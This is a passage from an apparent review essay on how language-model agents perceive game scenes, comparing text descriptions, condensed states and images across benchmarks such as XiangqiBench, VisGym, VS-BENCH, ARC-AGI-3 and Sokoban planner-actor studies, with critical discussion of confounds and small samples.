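Chittepu and colleagues use a genetic search, which keeps the better candidate programs and varies them. A language model writes and combines the programs. The researchers score each program by running the agent with it and measuring the agent's success and the length of its input. They aim for short inputs but require success to stay close to that of the same agent with the full transcript.

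This is a looser standard than BLINDER's. In the potion room, moving south and then southwest reaches the potion as quickly as moving southwest and then south. If the expert took the second route, BLINDER gives less reward to a description that leads the actor to the first, although both work. Chittepu and colleagues put the difference into a chain of inequalities:

J(full) − J(short) ≤ |J(full) − J(short)| ≤ B

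J is the expected success rate, with either the full transcript or the short state. B is the total difference, summed over all steps, between the agent's action probabilities with the short state and those with the full transcript. Keeping B small guarantees similar success, but it rules out programs that lead to different but equally good actions. Requiring equal success would rule out programs that improve it. The search limits only the loss of success, which allows the widest choice of short states.

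They tested the method on ten families of tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. The programs cut the input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. Average success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full transcript (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

The shorter text thus saved computation but, unlike in the 2023 study, did not clearly raise success. Perhaps extra text hurt the actor's performance less than it hurt that of Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, or old observations may distract a model less than irrelevant facts about the present scene do. The two studies differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

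Experiments with web agents show more clearly that cutting the wrong text can hurt performance. *FocusAgent* (2025) tests ways of trimming the text version of a web page before an agent based on GPT-4.1 reads it. Two simple methods keep the passages most similar to the task's wording, one by matching keywords and the other by comparing numerical representations of meaning. Both lowered success by 8 to 10 points when the page was cut to 2,000 tokens, probably because an agent also needs parts of the page that the task does not mention. Similarly, if a NetHack task mentions only a potion and stairs, a search based on its wording would miss the lava.

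*FocusAgent* also found that stronger models trimmed text better, and that keeping the necessary context mattered more than how much text was removed. This makes it doubtful that BLINDER's gains came from shorter text alone, although web pages and NetHack rooms are quite different kinds of text.

Another reason to select facts is to remove repetition. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), one model extracts facts from experience, and a further step merges overlapping facts and deletes those that follow trivially from others. These deletions may hurt a real model, even though an ideal reader could infer the missing facts. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, restating inferable facts greatly improved a small model's first moves. Merging also rewrites facts, which can introduce errors that selecting whole statements cannot.

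### When another model rewrites the scene

The plainest example of such an error in the 2023 study is the summary "You have an apple", written while the apple was still on the floor. For the same scene, BLINDER selected the apple's correct position, along with three true but useless facts about the sling, the time and the player's condition.

A false fact can be worse than a missing one. An actor told nothing about the apple might explore, but one told that it has the apple will skip a necessary step. The summary may have presented the goal as the current state, since the task's wording mentions picking up an apple. Model size also mattered, as the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 failed to produce any useful summaries, even though it was large enough to serve as BLINDER's value model.

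Newer models do better at rewriting. The BabyAI agent of Fernandes and colleagues, which condenses the game's description in one call and chooses an action in a second, uses GPT-OSS-20B for both. This is a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The comparison is with a single call that reads the original text and chooses directly. A "plain" prompt gives the task and the actions, while a "guided" prompt adds advice about navigation and how each task ends. Average success over five kinds of task was:

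| Prompt | One call, 1 step of history | One call, 16 steps of history | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.5% | 29.3% | 59.8% |
| Guided | 57.7% | 58.5% | 65.5% |

With plain prompts, the second call doubled the success rate even though the one-call agent had far more history. With guided prompts, the gain over that agent fell to seven points, so a better prompt provides much of the same benefit as the extra call. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rewritten description from the effect of the extra computation, because a two-call agent generates more text before it acts.

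Fernandes and colleagues then used an automatic search to improve the prompts. One model examined episodes, identified whether the describing or the acting prompt had caused a failure, and proposed a change. Another model rewrote the prompt, and the search kept the new version only if it scored better. Average success with guided prompts rose from 65.5% to 79.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from PutNext, a task in which the agent must put one object next to another. Success on PutNext rose from 8.3% to 72.5%.

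The large gain on PutNext does not come purely from better descriptions. The models that revised the prompts had information about the game's physics that the playing agent lacked, and they could write it into the agent's instructions. The same kind of optimization also raised the one-call agent's success at picking up objects from 16.7% to 74.2%, without any rewriting of the scene.

### Misread squares

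Facts can also be wrong because a sensor is unreliable. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) simulates this in a text grid game. The agent sees a five-by-five window around itself and has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The program randomly replaces some symbols in this view with wrong ones or with a symbol that marks the square as unknown.

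In the main test, between 0 and 20% of squares were wrong, an average of two or three in a window of 25. Moves also failed at times, hazards spread and the agent sometimes jumped to another place. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash finished between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the model and the size of the grid. Qwen3, without its reasoning mode, finished almost none. These figures do not isolate the effect of misread squares, because the other problems occurred in the same games. All five models are now at least one generation old.

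A second test varied only the rate of misread squares, with the other disturbances switched off. Gemini 3 Flash did worse at high rates, as one would expect, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best at moderate rates. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some noise may help an agent adapt, and point to similar findings with artificial neural networks.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Each point on their curves is based on five games, so one extra win moves it by 20 percentage points. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would win two games or fewer in about 32% of sets of five, and four or five games in about 34%. A rise from 40% to 80% and back could therefore appear without any change in ability. The test suggests that a few wrong squares don't always stop an agent from winning if it can look again, but it is too small to establish how much error each model tolerates.

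### Chinese chess without a fresh board

The largest of these recent experiments withheld the board in Chinese chess. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, built XiangqiBench from 119 endgames in which the model's side can force checkmate. The model plays against a strong chess engine. It has 40 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), and the known winning lines take between 3 and 11. Twelve models played every position three times in each of two settings:

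- **Sighted.** After every move, the model received the board as text and a list of legal moves. It could also try out a line of play on a copy of the board.
- **Restricted.** The model saw the board once, at the start. After that, it learned only which moves the two sides had made, along with captures, checks and the remaining material.

Average success fell from 4.15% to 1.82% in the restricted setting, and every model did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, fell from 22.1% to 14.0%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 9.0% to 3.4%. The share of games lost through invalid actions or missing commands rose from 2.7% to 27.6%. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 93.8% of their restricted games this way.

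The restricted setting also had a different prompt, which described the normal opening position of Chinese chess, although the first message showed an endgame. Of the first-turn moves that the game rejected in this setting, 70.5% would have been legal only from the normal opening, compared with 2.6% in the sighted setting. Many models were apparently acting on the opening position because the prompt had described it, so the results do not necessarily show that they could not keep track of the board.

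Chai and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with the two strongest models. They used one correct endgame prompt throughout and separately removed the fresh board and the commands that let a model inspect the position and try out moves. Each model played only positions it had won at least once in the sighted setting, and it played each of them three times. The last row gives the original restricted results on the same positions.

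| Information supplied | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 positions | GPT-5.5, 21 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh board and commands | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Fresh board only | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Commands only | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original restricted setting | 20.0% | 9.5% |

With the prompt corrected, Gemini won four fewer games out of 60 when both kinds of help were removed, and GPT-5.5 won one fewer out of 63. Differences that small could easily be chance. Most of the original drop therefore came from other features of the restricted setting, including its misleading prompt. Oddly, removing only one kind of help hurt performance more than removing both, and Chai and colleagues decline to interpret this because there were so few games.

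The result applies only to missing text that a careful player could work out, because the starting position and the list of moves determine the board exactly. The games were also short. In NetHack, an actor cannot work out from its own moves where an unseen monster has gone, and an episode may run for thousands of steps. Good tracking over nine half-moves is little evidence that a model could handle either problem.

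XiangqiBench also gave the models a false fact by accident. A software fault made the text report that no move gave check, even when one did. All 57,000 of these reports in the main experiment read "No", in both settings. The models could have worked out the truth from the board, and the fault did not change who won a finished game, but it may have changed how the models played. The later experiment used a corrected report but did not test the effect of the correction separately.

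The benchmark results are another reason to be careful with BLINDER's reward, which measures agreement with an expert one action at a time. In the sighted setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro began with the engine's preferred move in 45.1% of games but won only 22.1%. Across all 12 models, 13.9% of games that began with that move were won, compared with 0.8% of games that began differently. The right first move was close to necessary, but several more good moves had to follow. Gemini won 46 positions at least once in three attempts, but only seven of them every time. A description can therefore make an agent more likely to take the expert's next action even though the agent still seldom finishes the task.

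## Experiments that give the same model words or pictures

Researchers can also test the same model on the same task twice, once with observations in words and once with pictures. The difference in score shows how much the form of the observation matters for that model. BALROG included an early comparison of this kind, but it added pictures to the words instead of replacing them.

### BALROG's image on top of the text

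Paglieri and colleagues tested seven models on the BALROG games in two formats, one with only the language description and one that added an image of the current scene. Earlier steps stayed in text in both formats because processing more images would have cost too much. Each game gives a progress score from 0 to 100, and the table shows the averages.

| Model | Text only | Text plus image |
|---|---|---|
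| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6% | 14.9% |

With the picture added, GPT-4o lost about ten points although it still had the full description. The image seems to have made it use the text less well, as irrelevant sentences can. Failing to read the picture can't fully explain the drop, since a model that ignored the picture would have scored the same as before. Paglieri and colleagues point out that many models learned from captioned natural photographs, which look quite unlike a game's grid. They suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coped better partly because Anthropic had trained it to use computers.

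The two columns also cover different games. TextWorld is entirely text, so it can count only towards the text-only average. Both Gemini models scored zero on it because Google's service flagged the prompts as unsafe. If the six games have equal weight, leaving out that zero raises Gemini 1.5 Pro's text-only average from 21.0% to 25.2%, which accounts for nearly all of its apparent gain from images. The same correction raises Gemini 1.5 Flash's average to 17.6% and turns its tiny gain into a loss. The other models' averages also need correcting, by amounts that depend on their TextWorld scores. NetHack hardly affects the comparison because every model scored close to zero on it.

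### Puzzles redrawn in keyboard characters

A cleaner test replaces the picture with text. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for some of its 17 visual tasks, which range from jigsaws and mazes to a simulated robot arm. Even the best of the 12 models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved only 46.6% of the easy versions and 26.0% of the hard ones.

To find out what was holding the models back, Wang and colleagues redrew four puzzles as character maps:

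- a maze seen from above
- a sliding-block puzzle
- a puzzle in which the player fits pieces into a grid
- an equation made of matchsticks, which the player corrects by moving sticks

Wang and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V. On most of the puzzles, GPT-5 did much better with text than with pictures, and its success rate was often three to four times as high. The researchers conclude that its main weakness was reading the pictures, more than planning over many steps.

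Text helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on one puzzle, hurt it on another and made no significant difference on two. This fits with its scores on the original pictures, where it was the strongest of the leading models on both the maze and the sliding blocks. A model that already reads a picture well has less to gain from an exact map of it. The open-weight models did poorly with both pictures and text, so a correct map was not enough for them.

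The matchstick equation went the other way, and all four models did substantially better with the picture. The text version drew each digit and sign in the style of figlet, a program that builds large letters out of small characters. In figlet's standard style, a 5 looks like this:

```
 ____
| ___|
|___ \
 ___) |
|____/
```

A model receives this as five successive lines of punctuation. It has to connect strokes on different lines, and in a full equation each line contains pieces of several digits. Wang and colleagues blame the irregular shapes and spacing, which distort the digits. In a maze, by contrast, one character stands for one square, as in NetHack's map. Text is therefore useful only if it suits the scene, and a poor drawing in characters can be harder to read than an image.

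### Feedback, history and a picture of the goal

The VisGym tasks normally include short written messages after each action, for example when a move runs into a wall or a block slides into an occupied cell. Wang and colleagues removed these messages from four tasks but kept the pictures. The average success of all four models fell.

Much of the missing information could still be inferred from the pictures. If a move into a wall fails, the next picture is the same as the last one, but the models apparently often missed this. A sentence such as "the move was blocked" can therefore be valuable to an agent that plays from pictures, even if nothing else about the scene is in words.

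Another test varied how much of the episode stayed in the prompt: only the current turn, the last two turns, the last four, or all. Success generally rose up to about four turns and fell when the models got the full history. But GPT-5 benefited from a longer history when it had to rotate a matchstick without knowing how far each command would move it, which earlier turns showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also benefited from a longer history in the maze but did worse with it on the sliding blocks.

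The old turns in this test contained pictures, so the drop doesn't show that old text does the same harm. In the text games of Chittepu and colleagues, replacing the full transcript with a short state left success about the same. The VisGym episodes were also short. They were limited to 20 or 30 steps, depending on the task, and for most models, successful episodes typically took three to five.

The most direct evidence of misreading came when Wang and colleagues tried to make the tasks easier by showing the models a picture of the finished puzzle at the start. This helped a good deal overall, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on two of the five puzzles, the matchstick equation and Zoom-In. They often stopped early, even though the puzzle visibly did not match the picture.

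Wang and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 pairs of starting and finished pictures for each puzzle and asked whether the two pictures in each pair looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes for 80% of the Zoom-In pairs, 57% of the matchstick pairs, and 18%, 2% and 0% of the pairs for the other three puzzles. Although it often failed to tell a solved matchstick equation from an unsolved one by looking, it still did better with the pictures than with the figlet characters.

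### Board games and video games

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, tested models in games with two players. For three of the games they also replaced the images with text descriptions:

- Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own
- Breakthrough, a board game on 64 squares
- Monster Hunt, in which two players on a grid of 25 squares either collect apples alone or defeat a monster together

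A score of 0 means the model plays no better than random, and 100 means it plays as well as a strong reference player. The last row gives the average score of the eight models that reason at length before answering.

| Model | Hanabi, image | Hanabi, text | Breakthrough, image | Breakthrough, text | Monster Hunt, image | Monster Hunt, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55.8 | 62.9 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 24.0 | 45.3 |
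| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.9 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 21.5 | 50.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.7 | 33.8 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 | 37.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 23.2 |
| Average of eight | 27.8 | 29.3 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 19.9 | 27.1 |

The average gains from text are small, and many of the individual differences could be chance. Each model played only ten games of Hanabi, in which one careless move can lose the last life token and reduce a good score to zero. In Breakthrough, the score is the percentage of 20 games won, so o3's gain of 15 points is a difference of three games. The same study's main results list o3's score with images as 65.0 instead of 80.0, a discrepancy as large as the gain.

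The clearest gains from text were in Monster Hunt, where o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both roughly doubled their scores. A separate image-recognition test suggests why. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 98.5% of squares correctly in Breakthrough, about one mistake per board, but only 73.0% in Monster Hunt, about seven mistakes on a board of 25 squares. Text did not improve its score in Breakthrough but raised it by 29 points in Monster Hunt, as one would expect if text mainly helps by removing misread squares.

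Other models don't fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and UI-TARS 1.5, a model made for operating software from screenshots, did worse with text than with images in Monster Hunt. In the same game, o3 was slightly worse at predicting the other player's next move with text (50.8% correct, compared with 57.8% with images), although its own play improved.

Single-player games show a sharper difference between strong and weak models. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness with modules that researchers can switch on and off. In grid games, one module, a describer, reads the game's own data and replaces the screenshot with a list of objects and their coordinates, such as "Box at (2,3)". The 2025 version of the paper tests this describer by itself in Sokoban and in 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. It labels the condition "vision", although the module supplies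 text. Scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Sokoban, screenshot | Sokoban, text | 2048, screenshot | 2048, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 | 120.5 | 117.4 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 117.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.7 | 114.2 | 115.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 73.3 |

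In Sokoban, text multiplied the scores of the two strongest models but did not help the three weakest, which could not solve the puzzles even with exact coordinates. In 2048, where a random player scores about 100, a memory of recent moves often mattered more than text. GPT-4o's score rose from 70.4 to 107.0 with memory alone. The tiles in 2048 have numbers printed on them, so the screenshot is probably already easy to read.

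*V-MAGE* (2025) reports the same pattern in two action games. Text describing the game state raised GPT-4o's score from 0.57 to 4.55 in Flappy Bird and from 0.20 to 3.89 in Pong, though people score above 10. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, dropped from 0.8 to 0.35 in Flappy Bird and hardly changed in Pong. Vision is the limiting factor only when a model is otherwise good enough at the game.

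### Newer models and a reversal

All of those models are at least a generation old. With models from mid to late 2026, text no longer regularly does better than pictures, and the result depends heavily on how the text is laid out, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in Craftax.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared text and pictures using the same model in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without rules or stated goals. Each frame is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The usual text version writes the grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. The score, out of 100, depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with first-time human players.

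The organisers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 with their harness and text grids. Han and colleagues replaced the grids with images in the same harness and got 47.32. The images may not account for all of this large gain, because the two scores come from different groups and the runs may have differed in other ways.

The comparison within Han and colleagues' own harness is cleaner and shows almost no difference in performance. That harness lets the agent keep notes, return to any earlier frame and enlarge parts of it. The agent scored 99.00 with images and got comparable results with text grids, using slightly more actions. The main difference was that it used 71.9 million tokens per game with text and 30.7 million with images.

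Length may also explain part of the gap in the simpler harness. A text grid takes about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, so a 200,000-token prompt holds about 50 grids or 650 images. The organisers' protocol supplies up to seven frames after each action, so an agent that reads grids can run out of room for its history much sooner than one that reads images. The text also separates neighbouring squares, since each square is 64 numbers away from the one directly below it.

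Changes to the harness affected the score far more than the choice between words and pictures. Longer time limits, a continuous conversation and the notes raised the image agent's score from 47.32 to 70.05, and the ability to look again at old frames raised it to 94.10. A tool that gives the exact colour values of chosen pixels as numbers added the last five points, so the best image agent could also request a little text. Text-grid agents can also reach the top. Tycho, a system that Han and colleagues list, scored 100 with GPT-5.6 Sol by writing programs that model each game.

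The images in ARC-AGI-3 are unusually clean. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in three dimensions, the score fell from 99.00 to 84.12. Recent models can still do badly with pictures that they have to search piece by piece, for instance to count faces. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered nine of 85 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered three, while people averaged 96.1%. That exam has no text version, so it doesn't measure how much a description would help.

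*ICLWorld* (2026) tests current models on the same tasks with a rule given either in writing or as a video demonstration. In computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well with both, to within two points. The other four models did better with text, by 6.1 points on average and by 9.1 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Text helped most with rules that a video doesn't show directly, such as which procedure to follow or which items to select. Agents learned rules that are visible in the finished result, such as an arrangement of objects, equally well from either form. The experiment varies how the agent learns the rule, not how it sees the scene, but it suggests that much of text's earlier advantage has disappeared for the strongest models.

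### What error-free text leaves untested

Most of the game experiments share a confound. Their text comes from the game's internal state, so it never misidentifies an object, whereas a model given a picture of the same scene must identify the objects itself. The experiments therefore compare perfect perception with the model's own perception, as well as words with pictures.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model chooses a good move 90% of the time when it has the right facts. If it reads 80% of pictures correctly and a misreading always leads to a bad move, it will choose a good move 72% of the time from pictures, compared with 90% from accurate text descriptions.

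| What the model acts on | Good moves |
|---|---|
| Text from the internal game state | 90% |
| The picture | 0.8 × 90% = 72% |
| A caption that the model first writes from the picture | 0.8 × 90% = 72% |

In this example, the model scores 18 points higher with text than with the picture, but only because the text comes from the simulator's exact record. The advantage disappears when the model has to write the text itself, because its misreadings of the picture carry over into the caption. With a real caption, the model could score below 72% if the caption left out a fact that mattered, or above 72% if writing the scene down helped it reason.

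The results from VisGym and the Sokoban test therefore do not show that captions made from images work better than the images. Neither does Li and colleagues' comparison of a planner's choices with an actor's, which used screenshots and matching text, because they generated the text from the recorded board. These experiments leave open whether a robot's actor does better with 90 template sentences than with the photograph.

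Omissions in a game's text can also put the text condition at a disadvantage. Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, examined one ARC-AGI-3 game and found that the animation between two turns contained information relevant to the task. The text grid lacked this information because it recorded the scene only after it had settled. An agent given pictures would also miss it if it received only the last frame.

A fair test of captions needs a describer that works from the image. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) has one describer that supplies the game state as text and another in which a vision-language model describes the rendered screen. The harness of Hu and colleagues also has both, but for different games. In Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 model describes the screen. In the 2025 version, these descriptions mattered less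 than exact coordinates did in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With descriptions and memory both switched on, six of ten models got further in Super Mario Bros. and four got less far. These results would be expected if captions repeat the errors of the model that writes them, but Super Mario Bros. also differs from Sokoban in many other ways.

Outside games, *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It presents the same written problem in three forms: as text, as an image of that text, and as text that the model itself has copied out of the image. With A for accuracy, the three scores split the total loss into two parts:

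A(text) − A(image) = [A(text) − A(copied text)] + [A(copied text) − A(image)]

The first bracket is the loss from misreading the image. The second is the loss from reasoning from the image instead of from the model's own copy of the text. Every model did worse with images than with text, although the copies showed that the models could recover the problem from the image. Writing the content down first can therefore help with this kind of picture. But a printed problem is a favourable case, because a copy can preserve everything that matters in it, and no caption can do that for a room full of objects. The problems also did not require a sequence of actions.

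How much accuracy a model loses when pictures replace words depends on what the pictures show. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces single words in a question with pictures of the things they name. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one picture and by around 20 with more. It fell much less when the replacement was an image of the printed word, so most of the difficulty lay in recognising natural images. A model should therefore lose more accuracy with a photograph of a cluttered table than with a screenshot full of labels and numbers.

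The form of the input can also change what an agent does with facts it can read. In *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026), agents search for information and then answer a question, and some receive their history as an image of text to save tokens. Training raised one such agent's accuracy from 14.0% to 40.1%, but its accuracy on questions about the image's contents fell slightly, from 82.8% to 78.2%, so the gain must have come from something other than better reading. When the contents of the history were the same, the agent with the image answered right after the first search result in 55.4% of cases, compared with 29.8% for an agent with text. The two agents have the same architecture and size but may have been trained differently, so the image may not account for the whole difference.

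## Experiments that separate misreading the scene from choosing badly

Replacing a picture with text changes everything the model receives about a scene, but a finer test changes one belief at a time. Suppose the player in the potion room walks east into the lava. To tell whether this was a perception error or a decision error, a researcher can return to the moment before the step, add the sentence "there is lava two squares to the east", keep everything else the same and ask for an action again. If the actor now goes southwest, it had lacked a correct belief about the lava; if it still walks east, it made a decision error.

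The added sentence also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the lava, so the test needs a comparison with extra text that has the same form but no useful content. Even if the action improves, the test doesn't show why the actor lacked the belief. It may have misread a picture or overlooked a correct sentence already in its prompt.

### Two models report on the same board

The most detailed experiments come from Li and colleagues, who paired a planner model with an actor model. Each time the planner gave the actor a sub-goal, both models filled in a short form about the current scene, and neither saw the other's answers. In Sokoban, the form covered the number of boxes, targets and boxes already on targets, and the contents of the four squares next to the player. In MiniGrid, it covered keys, doors and the square directly ahead.

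A program then compared the two forms and recorded a mismatch if any entry differed. It also checked each form against the game's record and counted it as correct only if every entry was right. The test covered 16 pairings of models on 200 Sokoban and 150 MiniGrid levels, with eight runs per level. The models received either screenshots or text made from the game's record, and they played with extended reasoning switched off.

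| Planner and actor | Input | Forms differ | Planner correct | Actor correct | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, both roles | screenshot | 26.5% | 88.2% | 76.4% | 86.3% |
| | text | 9.6% | 98.4% | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, both roles | screenshot | 41.6% | 53.7% | 45.4% | 71.8% |
| | text | 2.5% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | screenshot | 61.9% | 52.0% | 24.1% | 47.2% |
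| | text | 9.4% | 98.9% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, both roles | screenshot | 83.6% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| | text | 92.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.2% |

When two models disagree, at least one has made a mistake, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. With screenshots, the two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol agreed at 58.4% of handovers, but the actor's form was correct at only 45.4%, so both copies must have given the same wrong answer at no fewer than 13% of handovers. The mismatch rate therefore misses some misreadings. It also counts trivial ones, such as a miscounted door on the far side of the room.

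Text descriptions nearly eliminated GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on the forms, so those errors came mostly from misreading the screenshots. They did not help Qwen3-VL-8B, which filled in fewer than 1% of forms correctly even from an error-free description. Accurate text eliminates the describer's mistakes, but a weak actor can still miscount the boxes in a character map.

It is harder to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14.3% of its runs with text, since about 98.5% of its forms were right. Poor planning is the most obvious explanation, but misreading the scene could also have contributed. The Sokoban form doesn't ask where the more distant boxes are, so it would not reveal a false belief about one of them. The few wrong forms could also matter, since a single bad push can make a level unsolvable.

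### One model, two readings

Two copies of the same model might disagree simply because language models give varying answers. Li and colleagues checked this by taking 300 scenes, fixing each role's prompt and collecting eight answers from each role. They then compared answers within a role and between roles:

excess = disagreement between roles − average disagreement within a role

When Claude Opus 5 was given screenshots, two answers from the same role differed about 27% of the time, and answers from different roles differed 50.3% of the time, an increase of 22.8 percentage points. The roles' prompts contained different earlier frames, and the actor's also contained the sub-goal. One or both of these differences seem to have affected how the model interpreted the current picture.

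GPT-5.6 Sol had an excess of only eight points because it often contradicted itself within a role, 35.4% of the time as planner and 41.5% as actor. Much of its disagreement therefore came from reading the same screenshot inconsistently with the same prompt. With text, the excess fell to about three points for both models.

### Why counting errors is not enough

GPT-5.6 Sol also sorted the failed runs by cause, and 85.0% of them contained at least one mismatch. This is weak evidence that misreading causes failure, because 82.9% of all runs in which the actor followed every sub-goal also contained one, whether or not they succeeded. If a pair disagrees at 26.5% of handovers and the disagreements are independent, it will disagree at least once in 79% of runs with only five handovers.

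Rescoring failures has a similar weakness. *SCOPE* (2026) tested agents that control a pan-tilt-zoom camera from spoken-style instructions. When it counted every failure it had attributed to the vision model as a success, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 82.0%. By that measure, perception would account for 46.7% of the errors. But *SCOPE* did not rerun the agents with the right facts, and some might then have made a different mistake. If the failures were attributed correctly, the 82.0% is better read as an upper estimate.

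### Giving the actor the right facts for one move

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the facts and asking for a new response. They took 300 Sokoban positions and gave the actor a sub-goal that was either feasible or blocked. They verified which it was by searching the game's possible moves. The right response was to hand control back to the planner if the sub-goal was blocked, and otherwise to make a move that brought the player closer to achieving it.

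The screenshot, sub-goal and actor stayed the same while the extra text varied. The text was either a form with random entries, the relevant facts as Claude Opus 5 had read them from the screenshot, or other text of similar length. This other text was irrelevant material for blocked sub-goals and true but unimportant facts for feasible ones.

| Actor | No extra text | Relevant facts | Random entries | Other text |
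|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked: handed back** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 94.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.9% | 84.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 29.2% | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| **Feasible: made progress** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.9% | 94.5% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.2% | 90.2% | 58.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48.7% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
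| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.2% | 80.9% | 29.2% | 35.8% |

When sub-goals were blocked, the relevant facts almost completely changed the behaviour of the three stronger actors, while random entries had no effect. The same kind of help also improved GPT-5.6 Sol's moves towards feasible sub-goals, so it hadn't simply become more inclined to give up.

The feasible cases are harder to interpret because random entries alone raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate by 19.5 points, compared with 51 points for relevant facts. Perhaps a list of board features, even a wrong one, led the model to look at the board more carefully. The 31.5-point difference is a fairer estimate of what the true content added.

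Misreading also can't fully explain why GPT-5.6 Sol handed back only 0.4% of blocked sub-goals without help. In the full runs, it filled in the actor's form correctly almost half the time. Those runs used different positions, but if it only needed a correct reading, it should have noticed far more obstacles. It seems to have accepted the planner's sub-goal without checking it until it was given extra facts that pointed to the problem. The control text for blocked sub-goals had nothing to do with the board, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the facts themselves helped and how much it helped to have attention drawn to the problem.

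The errors that remained after the models received the facts are better evidence of how they make decisions. Qwen3-VL-8B used the facts well when a sub-goal was feasible but still handed back fewer than a third of the blocked ones. Qwen3.6-27B usually recognised a blocked sub-goal but often chose a poor first move towards a feasible one. Some of these errors may still come from mistakes in the facts, since Claude Opus 5 doesn't read every screenshot correctly.

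### Correct facts for a whole game

In another experiment, Li and colleagues supplied completed forms throughout Sokoban runs, with entries from either Claude Opus 5 or the simulator.

| Planner and actor | Success, no forms supplied | Success, forms from Opus 5 | Success, forms from simulator | Actor's own forms correct, with simulator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 47.2% | 80.1% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
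| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B and 8B | 2.2% | 35.8% | 32.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, both roles | 2.2% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 54.1% |

The rise from 47.2% to 84.1% is the study's most striking result, but the starting figure is doubtful. Although the table is labelled Sokoban, its first column repeats the results for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined. Elsewhere, the study reports 75.1% for the same pair on Sokoban alone. From that baseline, the gain would be nine points instead of 37.

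Even the combined figure is hard to reconcile with the pair's separate results of 75.1% on Sokoban and 38.6% on MiniGrid, which would average about 59% over the 350 levels. The direction of the effect is plausible because it agrees with the single-move test, but its size is uncertain.

The remaining failures don't depend on the starting figure. When the simulator supplied the forms, the pair of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra still lost about 16% of its games, and the pair of Sol and GPT-5.5 lost about 28%. GPT-5.5 reported the board more accurately than Terra, yet its pair won less often, so something other than the reported facts must have caused the extra losses. The forms leave out the positions of most boxes and don't show whether a series of pushes will work, so a pair could have every entry right and still misplace a distant box or plan badly.

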